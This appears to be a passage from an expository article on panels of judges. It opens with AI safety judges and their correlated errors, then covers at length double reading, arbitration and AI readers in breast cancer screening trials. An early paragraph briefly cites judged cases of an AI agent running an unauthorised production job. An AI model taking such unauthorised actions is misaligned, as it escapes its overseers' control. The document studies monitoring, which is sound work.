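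Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to choosing members. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The right replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the judges they removed had mostly repeated one another's verdicts. They picked the replacements and measured the gain on the same data, so the gain would probably be smaller on new cases.

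Giving a judge different information can remove a blind spot. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 prompts whose safety depended on slang or events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.06 on average, while irrelevant explanations had little effect. Changing a judge's threshold would not have told it what the term meant. Similarly, a judge that reads the model's answer may recognise weapon instructions when a judge that reads only the request took it for fiction, and a probe may detect something that a text classifier misses. The developer has to measure whether these judges' errors are less alike.

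### Disagreements about evidence and about policy

Two judges may disagree because at least one has misread the request, or because they read it the same way but apply different policies. Alloula and colleagues treat reading the request and applying a policy as separate steps. A judge first works out what the request is about and how severe it is, then applies a policy to reach a verdict.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) measured something similar in 21 judges that compared pairs of answers. The judges largely agreed about each answer's qualities but sometimes chose different winners because they weighted those qualities differently. Apollo Research's cases fit this pattern. Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the unauthorised production run as a violation but described its impact as trivial. GPT-5.5 noted that the website token gave little access but still scored the case 7.

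Two judges can disagree often without either making a mistake, because they follow different policies. If one applied FlexBench's strict rule perfectly and the other applied its loose rule perfectly, they would disagree on a quarter of the test set, namely everything of low or moderate severity.

This kind of difference resembles a difference in thresholds, since both rules rank content by severity in the same order but have different cutoffs. Other policies change the order, so a threshold can't reproduce them. For example, no threshold on an ordinary harm score could implement a rule that treats every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe.

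A more accurate arbiter can help when one judge has misread the request, but it can't determine which policy is right, because its accuracy is measured against labels that someone wrote under a policy. Suppose one judge flags the question about self-harm resources under the strict rule and another clears it under the ordinary one. An arbiter trained on the strict labels will always match the first judge's verdict, and one trained on the ordinary labels will match the second's. The developer has to choose the rule, and can do so once for all such questions. If each judge reported a request's subject and severity separately from its verdict, the developer could see which disagreements come from different rules.

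## What does a second reader add in breast screening?

Two radiologists who read the same mammogram often make the same mistake, as two language models often do on the same request. A second reader should therefore add less than the formulas for independent judges predict. Breast screening programmes can measure how much the second reader adds, because they record both readers' verdicts.

### Three ways to act on two verdicts

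In a blinded programme, the second reader can't see the first reader's verdict. If the readers agree on whether a woman needs further tests, the programme usually follows their verdict. Programmes handle disagreements in three main ways.

Some programmes recall a woman if either reader wants to. This is the same rule as "refuse if either flags". Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, give "believe the positive" as another name for it.

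Other programmes use arbitration, in which a third reader decides when the first two disagree. If the third reader judges the mammogram without knowing what the disagreement was about, the result is a majority vote of three, but the programme needs the third vote only for disputed cases. Geijer and Geijer call this pseudo-arbitration. In ordinary arbitration, the third reader knows about the disagreement, so the third verdict isn't independent.

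In consensus, the original readers discuss the case. No formula describes this exactly, but at its best it resembles score pooling, because the readers can tell each other how suspicious they are and why. In Norway's programme, readers score each mammogram from 1 to 5. According to *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009), a score of 2 or more from either reader sends the mammogram to a consensus meeting. Such a low threshold is practical because a flag leads only to a discussion.

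A third reader who sees only the cases on which the first two disagree can't find a cancer that both missed, so the second reader has to find any extra cancers. England's *Arbitration guidance* therefore notes that an arbitrator can't increase sensitivity (the detection rate) but can reduce the number of women recalled.

### The English results

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them. Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%. The second reader alone had flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the centres found.

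The centres found about 10% more cancers and raised about 19% fewer false alarms than they would have by following the first reader's verdicts, and no change of threshold could have achieved both.

"Arbitration" covers two procedures here. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that 11 of the centres used a third reader and 22 used consensus.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger set of records from the same trial, which allows a comparison of several rules. The records cover 1,119,191 women. Of these, 382,490 had a blinded second reader, and the table covers only this group. Its "both" and "either" rows are calculated from the published totals and disagreement rates.

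| Who decides | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 19,456 (5.1%) | 3,066 |
| Second reader alone | 18,103 (4.7%) | 3,226 |
| Recall only if both flag | about 11,900 (3.1%) | about 2,940 |
| Recall if either flags | about 25,600 (6.7%) | at least 3,355 |
| Arbitration | 15,149 (4.0%) | 3,355 |

Arbitration found over 400 more cancers than the "both" rule would have, and recalled about 10,000 fewer women than the "either" rule would have. But the table makes arbitration look better than it was, because when an arbiter wrongly cleared a woman, her cancer wasn't found at that screen and so isn't counted in favour of the reader who flagged her.

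The second readers also found more cancers than the first readers, with fewer recalls. Cooper and colleagues suggest that more experienced staff may often read second. Double reading with arbitration found 9% more cancers than the first reader alone, but only 4% more than the second reader alone. Some of the apparent benefit of a second reader may therefore come from adding a better reader. For the same reason, a developer testing a panel of AI judges should compare the panel with its best member.

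### How independent are two radiologists?

These counts also show how often both blinded readers raised the same false alarm. Among women in whom the centres found no cancer, the first reader flagged 4.3% and the second 3.9%. Both readers flagged about 9,000 of these women, compared with about 640 expected if their verdicts had been independent.

That is a correlation of about 0.56, close to the 0.53 that *SynthAVE* measured for pairs of models from the same family. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but using human experts clearly doesn't guarantee independent errors, because many harmless lumps look suspicious to any competent reader.

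Arbitration usually applies only when the readers disagree, so it does not remove these shared false alarms. Some English centres therefore also arbitrated cases that both readers had flagged, to reduce recalls further.

Readers become less independent when they can see each other's verdicts. Cooper and colleagues estimated that when the first reader had flagged a woman at her first screen, the second reader also flagged her 69.8% of the time if blinded to that verdict and 74.7% of the time if not. When the first reader had cleared her, the second reader flagged her about 2.3% of the time either way, so unblinded second readers seem to have copied some of the first reader's flags but not the clearances.

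Copying a flag turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the case can skip arbitration. When the second reader wasn't blinded, the centres recalled 4.16% of women and found cancer in 20.6% of those recalled. With a blinded second reader, they recalled 3.96% and found cancer in 22.1% of those recalled. Blinding may not explain the whole difference, because the first readers, who had no earlier verdict to copy, also flagged fewer women in the blinded group.

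When a programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags, a second reader who copies the first can change the outcome only by copying a clearance. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study of such a programme, in which double reading caught 83.1% of cancers when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision and 75.5% when not. Blinding also raised the share of women recalled from 2.9% to 3.3%. The unblinded second readers probably deferred to some of the first readers' clearances.

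Seeing the first verdict does help in the serial systems described earlier, where the second judge makes the final decision. Under arbitration, a later step combines both verdicts, so if the second reader has relied on the first, that step counts the first reader's opinion twice.

### A Dutch programme without arbitration

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screens in the southern Netherlands. Thirteen radiologists, each reading at least 10,000 mammograms a year, worked in blinded pairs. The programme recalled every woman either radiologist flagged.

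| | First reader | Either reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 (3.0%) | 3,540 (3.6%) |
| Cancers found | 616 (6.2 per 1,000) | 698 (7.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 2,312 (23.4 per 1,000) | 2,842 (28.7 per 1,000) |

The second reader found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%, and added 530 false alarms. That is 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with about 3.8 for each cancer the first reader found. The extra flags were less reliable, as one would expect, because the first reader had usually flagged the obvious cancers already.

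The programme could instead have kept one reader and asked that reader to be more cautious. Van der Waal and colleagues' estimates for Dutch radiologists suggest that this would work much less well. Lowering the threshold from its present level would add 34 flags for each extra cancer found, while the second reader added only 7.5 recalls for each. The two studies cover different readers and periods, and count cancers somewhat differently, but the gap is large. A second reader notices some cancers that the first would flag only at a much lower threshold.

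Even with blinding, the two radiologists in each pair weren't completely independent, because both could see whether the radiographer who took the mammogram had noted that she would recall the woman. Two AI judges could also share an influence, for example if both read a warning from the same keyword filter.

### Reviews of the wider evidence

The English and Dutch programmes both found more cancers with a second reader, but only the English one recalled fewer women. The difference fits their rules for disagreements, since only the English rule, arbitration, can overrule the first reader's flags.

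*Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) found the same pattern in 17 studies. Double reading generally raised both the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. With arbitration, the odds of finding a cancer rose (95% confidence interval 2% to 15%) and the odds of recall fell (95% confidence interval 4% to 8%). The effect on recalls varied considerably between studies, so a new programme may not see the average effect.

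Taylor and Potts also reviewed ten studies of single readers using older software that marked suspicious areas. The software increased recalls but had no significant effect on the number of cancers found. Evidently, a second opinion can add false alarms without adding much useful information.

The evidence table in the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) gives more cautious figures on false alarms. It compares single reading with double reading followed by consensus or arbitration. Across three studies, the detection rate rose from 75% to 83%, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 95% to 96%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.3 for single reading and 2.7 for double reading. Pooling the scores of two independent readers would have given about 3.3.

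The table converts these percentages into ten fewer false positives per 1,000 women. But a footnote gives pooled false-positive rates of 47.0 per 1,000 for single reading and 46.1 for double reading, a difference of 0.9. Much of the apparent reduction may therefore come from rounding.

A second table, based on four studies, shows 443 *more* false positives per 100,000 mammograms with double reading. The confidence interval runs from a 2% reduction to a 19% increase. The Commission's experts rated both estimates as low certainty, so the guideline does not settle whether double reading raises or lowers false positives on average.

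The evidence on finding cancer is stronger. Seven studies covering 593,318 mammograms suggest that double reading finds 8% more cancers, and the experts rated this as moderate certainty. They recommended double reading only conditionally, mainly because just one of the studies used digital mammography. The English and Dutch series, both digital, weren't among the seven.

The guideline also notes that double reading helps more when readers have less experience. When both readers read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, double reading tends to increase recalls and false positives. The English readers had to meet that minimum, yet arbitration reduced their recalls. How a programme settles disagreements may matter as much as its readers' experience.

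### What would a lone reader have done?

Neither the English nor the Dutch study randomly assigned women to have one reader or two. Both used the first reader's verdicts to estimate what would have happened without a second reader, but the first readers knew that a colleague would check the same mammogram. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business, warn that readers working alone "may operate at a different standard or recall threshold". Coolen and colleagues raise the same concern about working without a "safety net".

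This could bias each study differently. As in the earlier calculations, each reader can flag fewer women when either one's flag is enough. A Dutch radiologist working alone might therefore have flagged more women and found some of the 82 extra cancers.

Arbitration lets readers flag more freely, since someone else can overrule them. An English radiologist working alone might have flagged fewer than 4.76% of women, in which case arbitration prevented fewer false alarms than it appears. The 6.19% for "either" is also hypothetical, and readers might have raised their thresholds if every flag had led to a recall.

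AI judges avoid part of this problem because a developer can run the same judge alone and in a panel, on the same requests and with the same instructions. Having another judge after it won't make it less careful unless its prompt mentions one. A fair comparison still needs the best threshold for each arrangement.

### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and treating it brings harm without benefit. Overdiagnosis is a particular concern with a second reader because the extra cancers that reader finds tend to be less advanced.

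In the English study, 30.5% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, compared with 22.0% of the others. Ductal carcinoma in situ consists of abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The extra invasive cancers were smaller, with an average diameter of 14.2 mm compared with 16.7 mm for the others, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. In the Dutch study, 59.0% of the extra invasive cancers had the lowest grade, in which cells look least abnormal, compared with 39.8% of those the first reader found.

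These differences probably mean that the second reader finds some dangerous cancers earlier and also finds more harmless ones. In Yee's figures, about two-thirds of the extra invasive cancers in England were intermediate or high grade, so it would be wrong to treat the whole group as harmless.

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screens after a clear mammogram, provide better evidence. If a second reader found only harmless cancers, the number of interval cancers wouldn't fall. In the European guideline's three studies of this outcome, double reading was associated with 172 interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms, compared with 220 for single reading. This suggests that at least some of the extra cancers found by a second reader would soon have caused symptoms. But the studies were observational, and the guideline found no estimates of the effect on deaths.

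Safety researchers face a similar problem when they count the harms that judges catch. A request may break the rules even though answering it would have hurt no one, perhaps because the user was only curious or could find the same information elsewhere. If a second judge mainly catches requests like these, it will be less useful than its detection rate suggests.

### The cost of readers' time

The European Commission puts the average time to read and report a digital mammogram at 33 to 48 seconds. At that speed, the second readings in the English study took about 12 to 17 hours for each extra cancer. Arbitration added to that time, but the centres recalled about 5,400 fewer women than the first reader had flagged, which saved appointments and tests.

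In the Netherlands, each screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than 10% of this paid for radiologists. If the two readers cost the same, the second one added at most €3.30 per woman, or about €4,000 per extra cancer, not counting follow-up tests. Coolen and colleagues therefore doubt that going back to one reader would save much.

A study in Barcelona concluded that double reading wasn't cost-effective, but it analysed only 28,636 mammograms. Coolen and colleagues report that double reading found about 0.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in that study, which wasn't statistically significant. That would be only about 11 extra cancers, so the study was probably too small to detect a benefit of the size seen elsewhere.

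A breast screening programme needs both money and enough trained readers to add a second reader. A second AI judge is much easier to add, so a smaller benefit can justify it.

### Why American screening mostly uses one reader

American radiologists have mostly read mammograms alone and recalled many more women. AuntMinnieEurope reports that, in one comparison, American programmes recalled 17.6% of women at their first screen, while two Danish programmes recalled 3% to 4%. CBS News' *Mammograms In U.S. And U.K* describes an older comparison with Britain, in which both countries detected about six cancers per 1,000 mammograms but American women had at least twice as many follow-up tests.

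The British programme is centralised and sets targets for finding many cancers with few recalls. American rules regulate facilities and radiologists but, according to UCSF (2003), don't mandate specific guidelines for interpreting mammograms, so American clinics had less outside pressure to add a second reader or reduce recalls.

They also had financial reasons not to. Diagnostic Imaging describes low payments for mammography and a constant threat of malpractice suits, which partly explains the high recall rates. About 25 years ago, CancerNetwork reported that double reading at one American centre added charges of $4.38 per mammogram, or $10,100 for each of the 11 extra cancers detected. The centre then began bringing in a third radiologist when the first two disagreed, to reduce recalls and costs.

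A second reader may also have less to add when the first already flags many women. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a quick second reading of 183,585 mammograms at Massachusetts General Hospital increased the number of cancers found by only 2.5%. But CancerNetwork describes a University of Vermont study of 15,985 mammograms in which the second reader was responsible for 10 of the 103 cancers found. That is close to the English share, so a high American recall rate doesn't always make a second reader redundant.

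The number of readers can't explain the whole difference between the countries. Cheung, Press and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*, note that the minimum yearly caseload is 480 mammograms in the United States and 5,000 in Europe. American radiologists may therefore have had less practice as well as lower thresholds, and a second reader would address only part of that.

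## Does it help to pair readers who differ in caution?

*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that some breast screening centres pair radiologists who recall many women with radiologists who recall few. They do so on intuition, with little evidence that it improves results, and most programmes pair whoever is available. Whether mixed pairs do better is hard to test because radiologists differ in skill as well as caution. A pair may do well because one member is good at finding cancer, regardless of how far apart their thresholds are.

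### Eight Dutch radiologists

Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 mammograms that eight Dutch radiologists read in 28 different pairs. Using only their own verdicts, the radiologists would have found an average of 63.9% of the cancers, with individual rates from 51.5% to 75.0%. Their recall rates ranged from 0.9% to 1.5%, and those who recalled more women tended to find more cancers (r = 0.75).

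Caution explains only part of that spread. The average figures correspond to a d′ of about 2.8. If all eight radiologists had shared that d′ and differed only in their thresholds, increasing the recall rate from 0.9% to 1.5% would have raised the detection rate from about 57% to 67%. The actual range of detection rates was more than twice as wide. The rest must come from differences in skill and from chance, which matters because each radiologist saw a limited number of cancers.

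Reading in pairs and discussing disagreements raised the average detection rate to 68.6%. Two of the eight readers specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader noticed. This suggests that a partner's skill matters a great deal, unless those two read second much more often than their colleagues.

Duijm and colleagues couldn't compare the 28 pairs with one another because the least active pair read 757 mammograms, which would include only five or six cancers. The second reader could also see the first reader's verdict, though the radiologists tried not to look at it before deciding.

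### Every possible pairing

A laboratory study avoids the problem of small numbers by having every radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers describes one by Brennan and colleagues, who took 12 radiologists' readings of a test set and calculated the results for all 10,395 ways of dividing the group into six pairs. The best sets of pairs were more accurate than single readers, and random sets were too, to some extent. The worst sets didn't find a significantly larger share of the cancers than single readers did.

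So it matters which readers are paired, but the study doesn't show how a programme should choose the pairs. Brennan and colleagues identified the best pairs after seeing the results, and luck will explain some of the success of the best of 10,395 arrangements.

Gommers also describes a study in which Gandomkar and colleagues tracked radiologists' eye movements to find a rule for choosing pairs in advance. Pairs whose members searched the images differently tended to be more accurate. This supports pairing people who look in different places, but that is a difference in the evidence they gather, not in their caution. The study also ranked only individual pairs and didn't check whether a whole group of radiologists would do better if paired this way.

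### Millions of real screens

Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, looked for a rule for pairing readers, using 3,592,414 real screens from Sweden, England and Norway. They classed each reader as high or low on how many women the reader flagged and on how many cancers the reader found. A reader who is high on both may just be cautious, and one who is low on both may just be permissive, but one who finds many cancers with few flags is probably skilled.

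Pairs of frequent flaggers flagged many women, pairs of infrequent flaggers flagged few, and mixed pairs fell in between. Across a whole programme, no way of pairing readers differed significantly from random pairing. The direction of the estimates also varied by country. Pairing readers with opposite flag rates seemed to find slightly more cancers with slightly fewer flags in England, but it seemed to find fewer cancers in Sweden and produce more flags in Norway.

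These results can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. Only one pair read each mammogram, and the margins of error were wide. In the English data, pairs with opposite flag rates found an estimated 9.4 cancers per 1,000 women, but the true figure could plausibly be between 7.9 and 10.8.

### A simulation that favours similar readers

The same group then built a statistical model to try many more pairings (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024, *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*). They gave each mammogram a level of suspiciousness and each reader two tendencies, one for flagging cancers and one for flagging healthy women. They fitted the model to the readers' real error rates and to how often real pairs disagreed, then simulated 1,460,000 screens for each country under several ways of pairing the same readers. They counted a woman as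 flagged if either reader flagged her.

| | Similar false-positive rates | Random pairs | Opposite false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sweden** | | | |
| Healthy women flagged | 4.50% | 4.74% | 4.80% |
| Cancers flagged | 66.8% | 68.0% | 67.9% |
| **England** | | | |
| Healthy women flagged | 5.51% | 5.76% | 5.84% |
| Cancers flagged | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| **Norway** | | | |
| Healthy women flagged | 8.03% | 8.30% | 8.40% |
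| Cancers flagged | 80.3% | 80.7% | 80.5% |

This is the closest to a direct test of mixed pairs of human readers. Mixed pairs raised the most false alarms in all three countries and found no more cancers than other pairs. Pairing similar readers cut false alarms by 3% to 5% compared with random pairing.

Pairing readers who differ in caution produces more false alarms because similar readers' false alarms overlap more. Suppose two readers each flag 2% of healthy women and two more cautious readers each flag 6%. If all four rank the women in the same order of suspicion, the cautious readers flag everyone the permissive readers flag, plus others. Pairing similar readers then means one pair flags 2% and the other 6%, an average of 4%. Pairing each cautious reader with a permissive one means both pairs flag 6%. If the readers' errors are independent, the difference almost disappears, because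 similar pairs flag an average of 7.80% and opposite pairs flag 7.88%. Real radiologists fall between these two cases.

The cancers that readers flag overlap in the same way. When the simulation paired readers with similar detection rates, English pairs flagged 81.2% of cancers instead of 85.4%. Ideal partners would therefore raise the same false alarms but find different cancers. Readers who differ only in caution can't do this, because the more cautious one raises more false alarms and finds more cancers. Pairing readers with similar false-positive rates worked in the simulation because those rates were only loosely linked to detection rates, which means the readers also differed in skill.

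Pairing readers this way may also reduce cancer detection. The drop in Swedish detection from 68.0% to 66.8% wasn't statistically significant, but if it is real, the programme would miss about one more cancer for every 42 false alarms it avoided. That would not be worthwhile, because a false alarm in this simulation only sends a mammogram to consensus or arbitration. There was no such drop in England.

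The model also leaves out the possibility that two readers are good at spotting different kinds of cancer, which could be an advantage of pairing them. It gives each reader a single tendency for all cancers, so no reader can be good at spotting calcifications but poor at spotting masses. It also predicted disagreements about cancers less well than disagreements about healthy women, because each real pair had seen few cancers.

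A developer can also give both judges the same moderate threshold and use them on every request, an option that a screening programme lacks. Gommers and colleagues could only rearrange existing readers, so pairing similar ones gave some women two cautious readers and others two permissive ones. They note that this would make results vary more from pair to pair.

Human readers may also change their thresholds when the system around them changes. English readers flagged slightly fewer women than Norwegian readers, 48.2 per 1,000 compared with 49.0, even though they found many more cancers. One explanation from Gommers and colleagues is that two flags usually lead straight to a recall in England, while in Norway a consensus meeting always decides. A radiologist who learned she had a very cautious partner might likewise adjust her threshold, but the simulation assumes she wouldn't.

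### Radiographers as extra readers

Radiographers, who take the mammograms, can also read them. In the Dutch study, two radiographers read each mammogram before the radiologists did, and the radiologists didn't know the radiographers' decisions. Adding the two radiographers to one radiologist, and recalling every woman any of the three flagged, would have raised the detection rate from 63.9% to 75.2% and the recall rate from 1.24% to 1.96%.

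The radiographers would have found 87 more cancers, with about nine extra recalls per cancer. Under the same rule, a second radiologist would have found 38 more, with about four extra recalls per cancer. The radiographers therefore seem more cautious, but caution doesn't fully explain the difference. By the bell-curve formula, a lone radiologist would have to recall about 2.4% of women to find as many cancers as the radiologist and two radiographers did by recalling 1.96%. The radiographers must have noticed some cancers that radiologists tended to overlook. There were also two of them, and they worked more independently than the second radiologist, who could see the first one's verdict.

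In practice, two radiologists reviewed the 713 cases that only the radiographers had flagged. They recalled 122 of the women, 36 of whom had cancer. Another 28 cancers were diagnosed later among the women they didn't recall. The review removed most of the false alarms, but it also missed nearly half of the cancers that only the radiographers had found.

The current Dutch programme still uses radiographers in a similar way, according to Gommers. If a radiologist clears a mammogram that the radiographer marked as suspicious, a pop-up appears, and the radiologist can ignore it or change the decision.

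### An AI reader with a chosen threshold

An AI reader produces a score, so researchers can choose how cautious it is. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. This design let the researchers compare several combinations of readers on the same women.

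The researchers used 6,625 older examinations to set the AI's threshold at a score of 53.4. At that score, the AI and one radiologist together would have found 2% more of the cancers in those examinations than two radiologists did. The threshold was therefore based on how the pair performed, as it should be, and not on how the AI performed alone.

| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled after discussion | Cancers found |
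|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers. It also flagged 21% more women, but the discussions removed the extra false alarms, and recalls fell by 4%. For every 100,000 women screened, the change would save radiologists 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions.

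*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), a Norwegian study, found that replacing one of the two readers with AI would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they spend much of their time on other tasks.

### Was the AI more cautious or more skilled?

The AI flagged more women than the average radiologist did, and it also flagged more of the cancers. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covers 54,991 of the women in the trial. By its counts, the AI flagged 5.5% of them and the average radiologist flagged 4.3%. Of the 235 cancers that the trial found in this group, the AI flagged 217, or 92%, and the average radiologist flagged 181, or 77%.

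If the average radiologist had lowered her threshold until she raised as many false alarms as the AI, the bell-curve formula suggests that she would have flagged about 80% of those cancers. So the AI's extra caution accounts for roughly 3 of the 15 percentage points between them, and its greater skill for the other 12. These detection rates are all too high, because they leave out cancers that nobody flagged or that were dismissed in discussion, but that shouldn't change the conclusion that skill mattered more than caution.

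A much larger British comparison gives a similar answer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's AI system on 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service screening services and followed the women for 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first reader flagged 43.7%. Both rates are low partly because they include cancers that appeared years later. The AI also wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women, compared with 4.8% for the first reader. If the first reader had wrongly flagged as many healthy women as the AI did, they would have found about 47% of the cancers, so the AI's greater caution explains only about a third of the gap. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, the number of cancers found rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%.

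In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (2024), a Danish team made the AI as cautious as the average first reader by setting its threshold so that both cleared the same share of healthy women. But we can't tell whether equal thresholds are better by comparing this study with ScreenTrustCAD, because the AI systems, the women and the rules for handling disagreements all differed.

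A proper test would run the same AI beside the same radiologists at several thresholds and compare the pairs at the same overall rate of false alarms. None of these studies reports such a test, but the ScreenTrustCAD data could support part of one. Every woman the AI flagged went on to a discussion, so researchers could raise the threshold after the fact and count the cancers the pair would have missed. They couldn't lower it as easily, since most women with lower scores had no further tests.

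In 2023, Gommers and colleagues suggested adjusting an AI's threshold to counter its partner's, so that it would be cautious beside a permissive radiologist. Their simulation of human pairs a year later weakened the case for this somewhat, because it favoured partners with similar false-positive rates. For now, that simulation is the best guide to setting an AI's threshold for a particular partner.

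### Whose flags did the radiologists believe?

A cautious AI is useful only if someone acts on its flags. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists who discussed the flagged cases could see which reader had flagged each one, the AI's score, and the areas the AI had marked.

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 0.5 |
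| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 28.3 |

The discussions led to a recall three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged the case as when only the AI had. Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag. Choosing more strictly which AI-flagged women to recall would produce a difference like this even if the two kinds of flag were equally reliable. But it wouldn't explain why the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers in total from almost the same number of cases.

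Dembrower and colleagues think the radiologists tended to dismiss the AI's flags because they knew two colleagues had already seen nothing suspicious. In their discussions, the radiologists dismissed 1,800 cases that only the AI had flagged. Nobody can say how many of those women had cancer until researchers count the cancers that appeared later.

Two flags were much stronger evidence of cancer when one came from a radiologist and the other from the AI. When both radiologists flagged a case and the AI cleared it, fewer than 2 in 100 cases led to a cancer diagnosis. When the AI and one radiologist flagged it, almost 10 in 100 did, even though the radiologists recalled fewer of those women. This is partly because the AI was more accurate, but also because two radiologists share many false alarms, so the second one's agreement adds little evidence.

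### Using AI to decide who gets a second reader

The Swedish MASAI trial used a threshold to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. An AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). The radiologists could also see what the AI had found suspicious. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

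*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the control group, and that radiologists did 44% less reading with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

The final results cover nearly 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that the AI-supported system is unlikely to be much worse on this measure, but not whether it is better.

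The detection rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Since false alarms were equally common, greater caution can't explain the extra cancers detected. The AI-supported system was better at telling cancer from healthy tissue (d′ of about 3.0, versus 2.8 without AI). But the trial tested the sorting and the AI's advice together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether a cut-off other than 10 would have worked better.

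### Two thresholds on one AI system

The PRAIM study in Germany comes closest to using a cautious and a permissive AI judge side by side. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI system used two thresholds, tagging mammograms with very low scores as normal and preparing an alert for those with very high scores. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The alert appeared only if a radiologist using the system had cleared the case. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

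The developers used older German screening data to set the thresholds, aiming to tag about 60% of mammograms as normal and to prepare alerts for 1.5%. The remaining mammograms, nearly 40%, got neither. The developers trained one model to tag normal mammograms while missing as few cancers as possible, and another to prepare alerts with as few false alarms as possible.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls per cancer. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whom the AI had tagged as normal, but only 20 had cancer, or about 95 recalls per cancer. The high threshold was therefore useful for finding cases that deserved another look, and the low threshold for finding cases where a radiologist's suspicion was usually wrong.

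After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. Recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The recall result depends heavily on the adjustment, because the raw rates were 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without. Radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the AI, and some chose after seeing the normal tag, so the two groups weren't alike to begin with.

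The system also saved some time. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group.

This scheme grew out of a retrospective study by Leibig and colleagues, in which the AI decided the clear cases and left the uncertain ones to a radiologist. The combination did better than either alone. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023) notes that when Leibig and colleagues made the AI decide every case, with a threshold meant to match a radiologist's detection rate, it was less accurate than a single radiologist. An AI that is mediocre on difficult mammograms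 can still be reliable when its scores are very high or very low, and two thresholds let a programme use it only for those cases.

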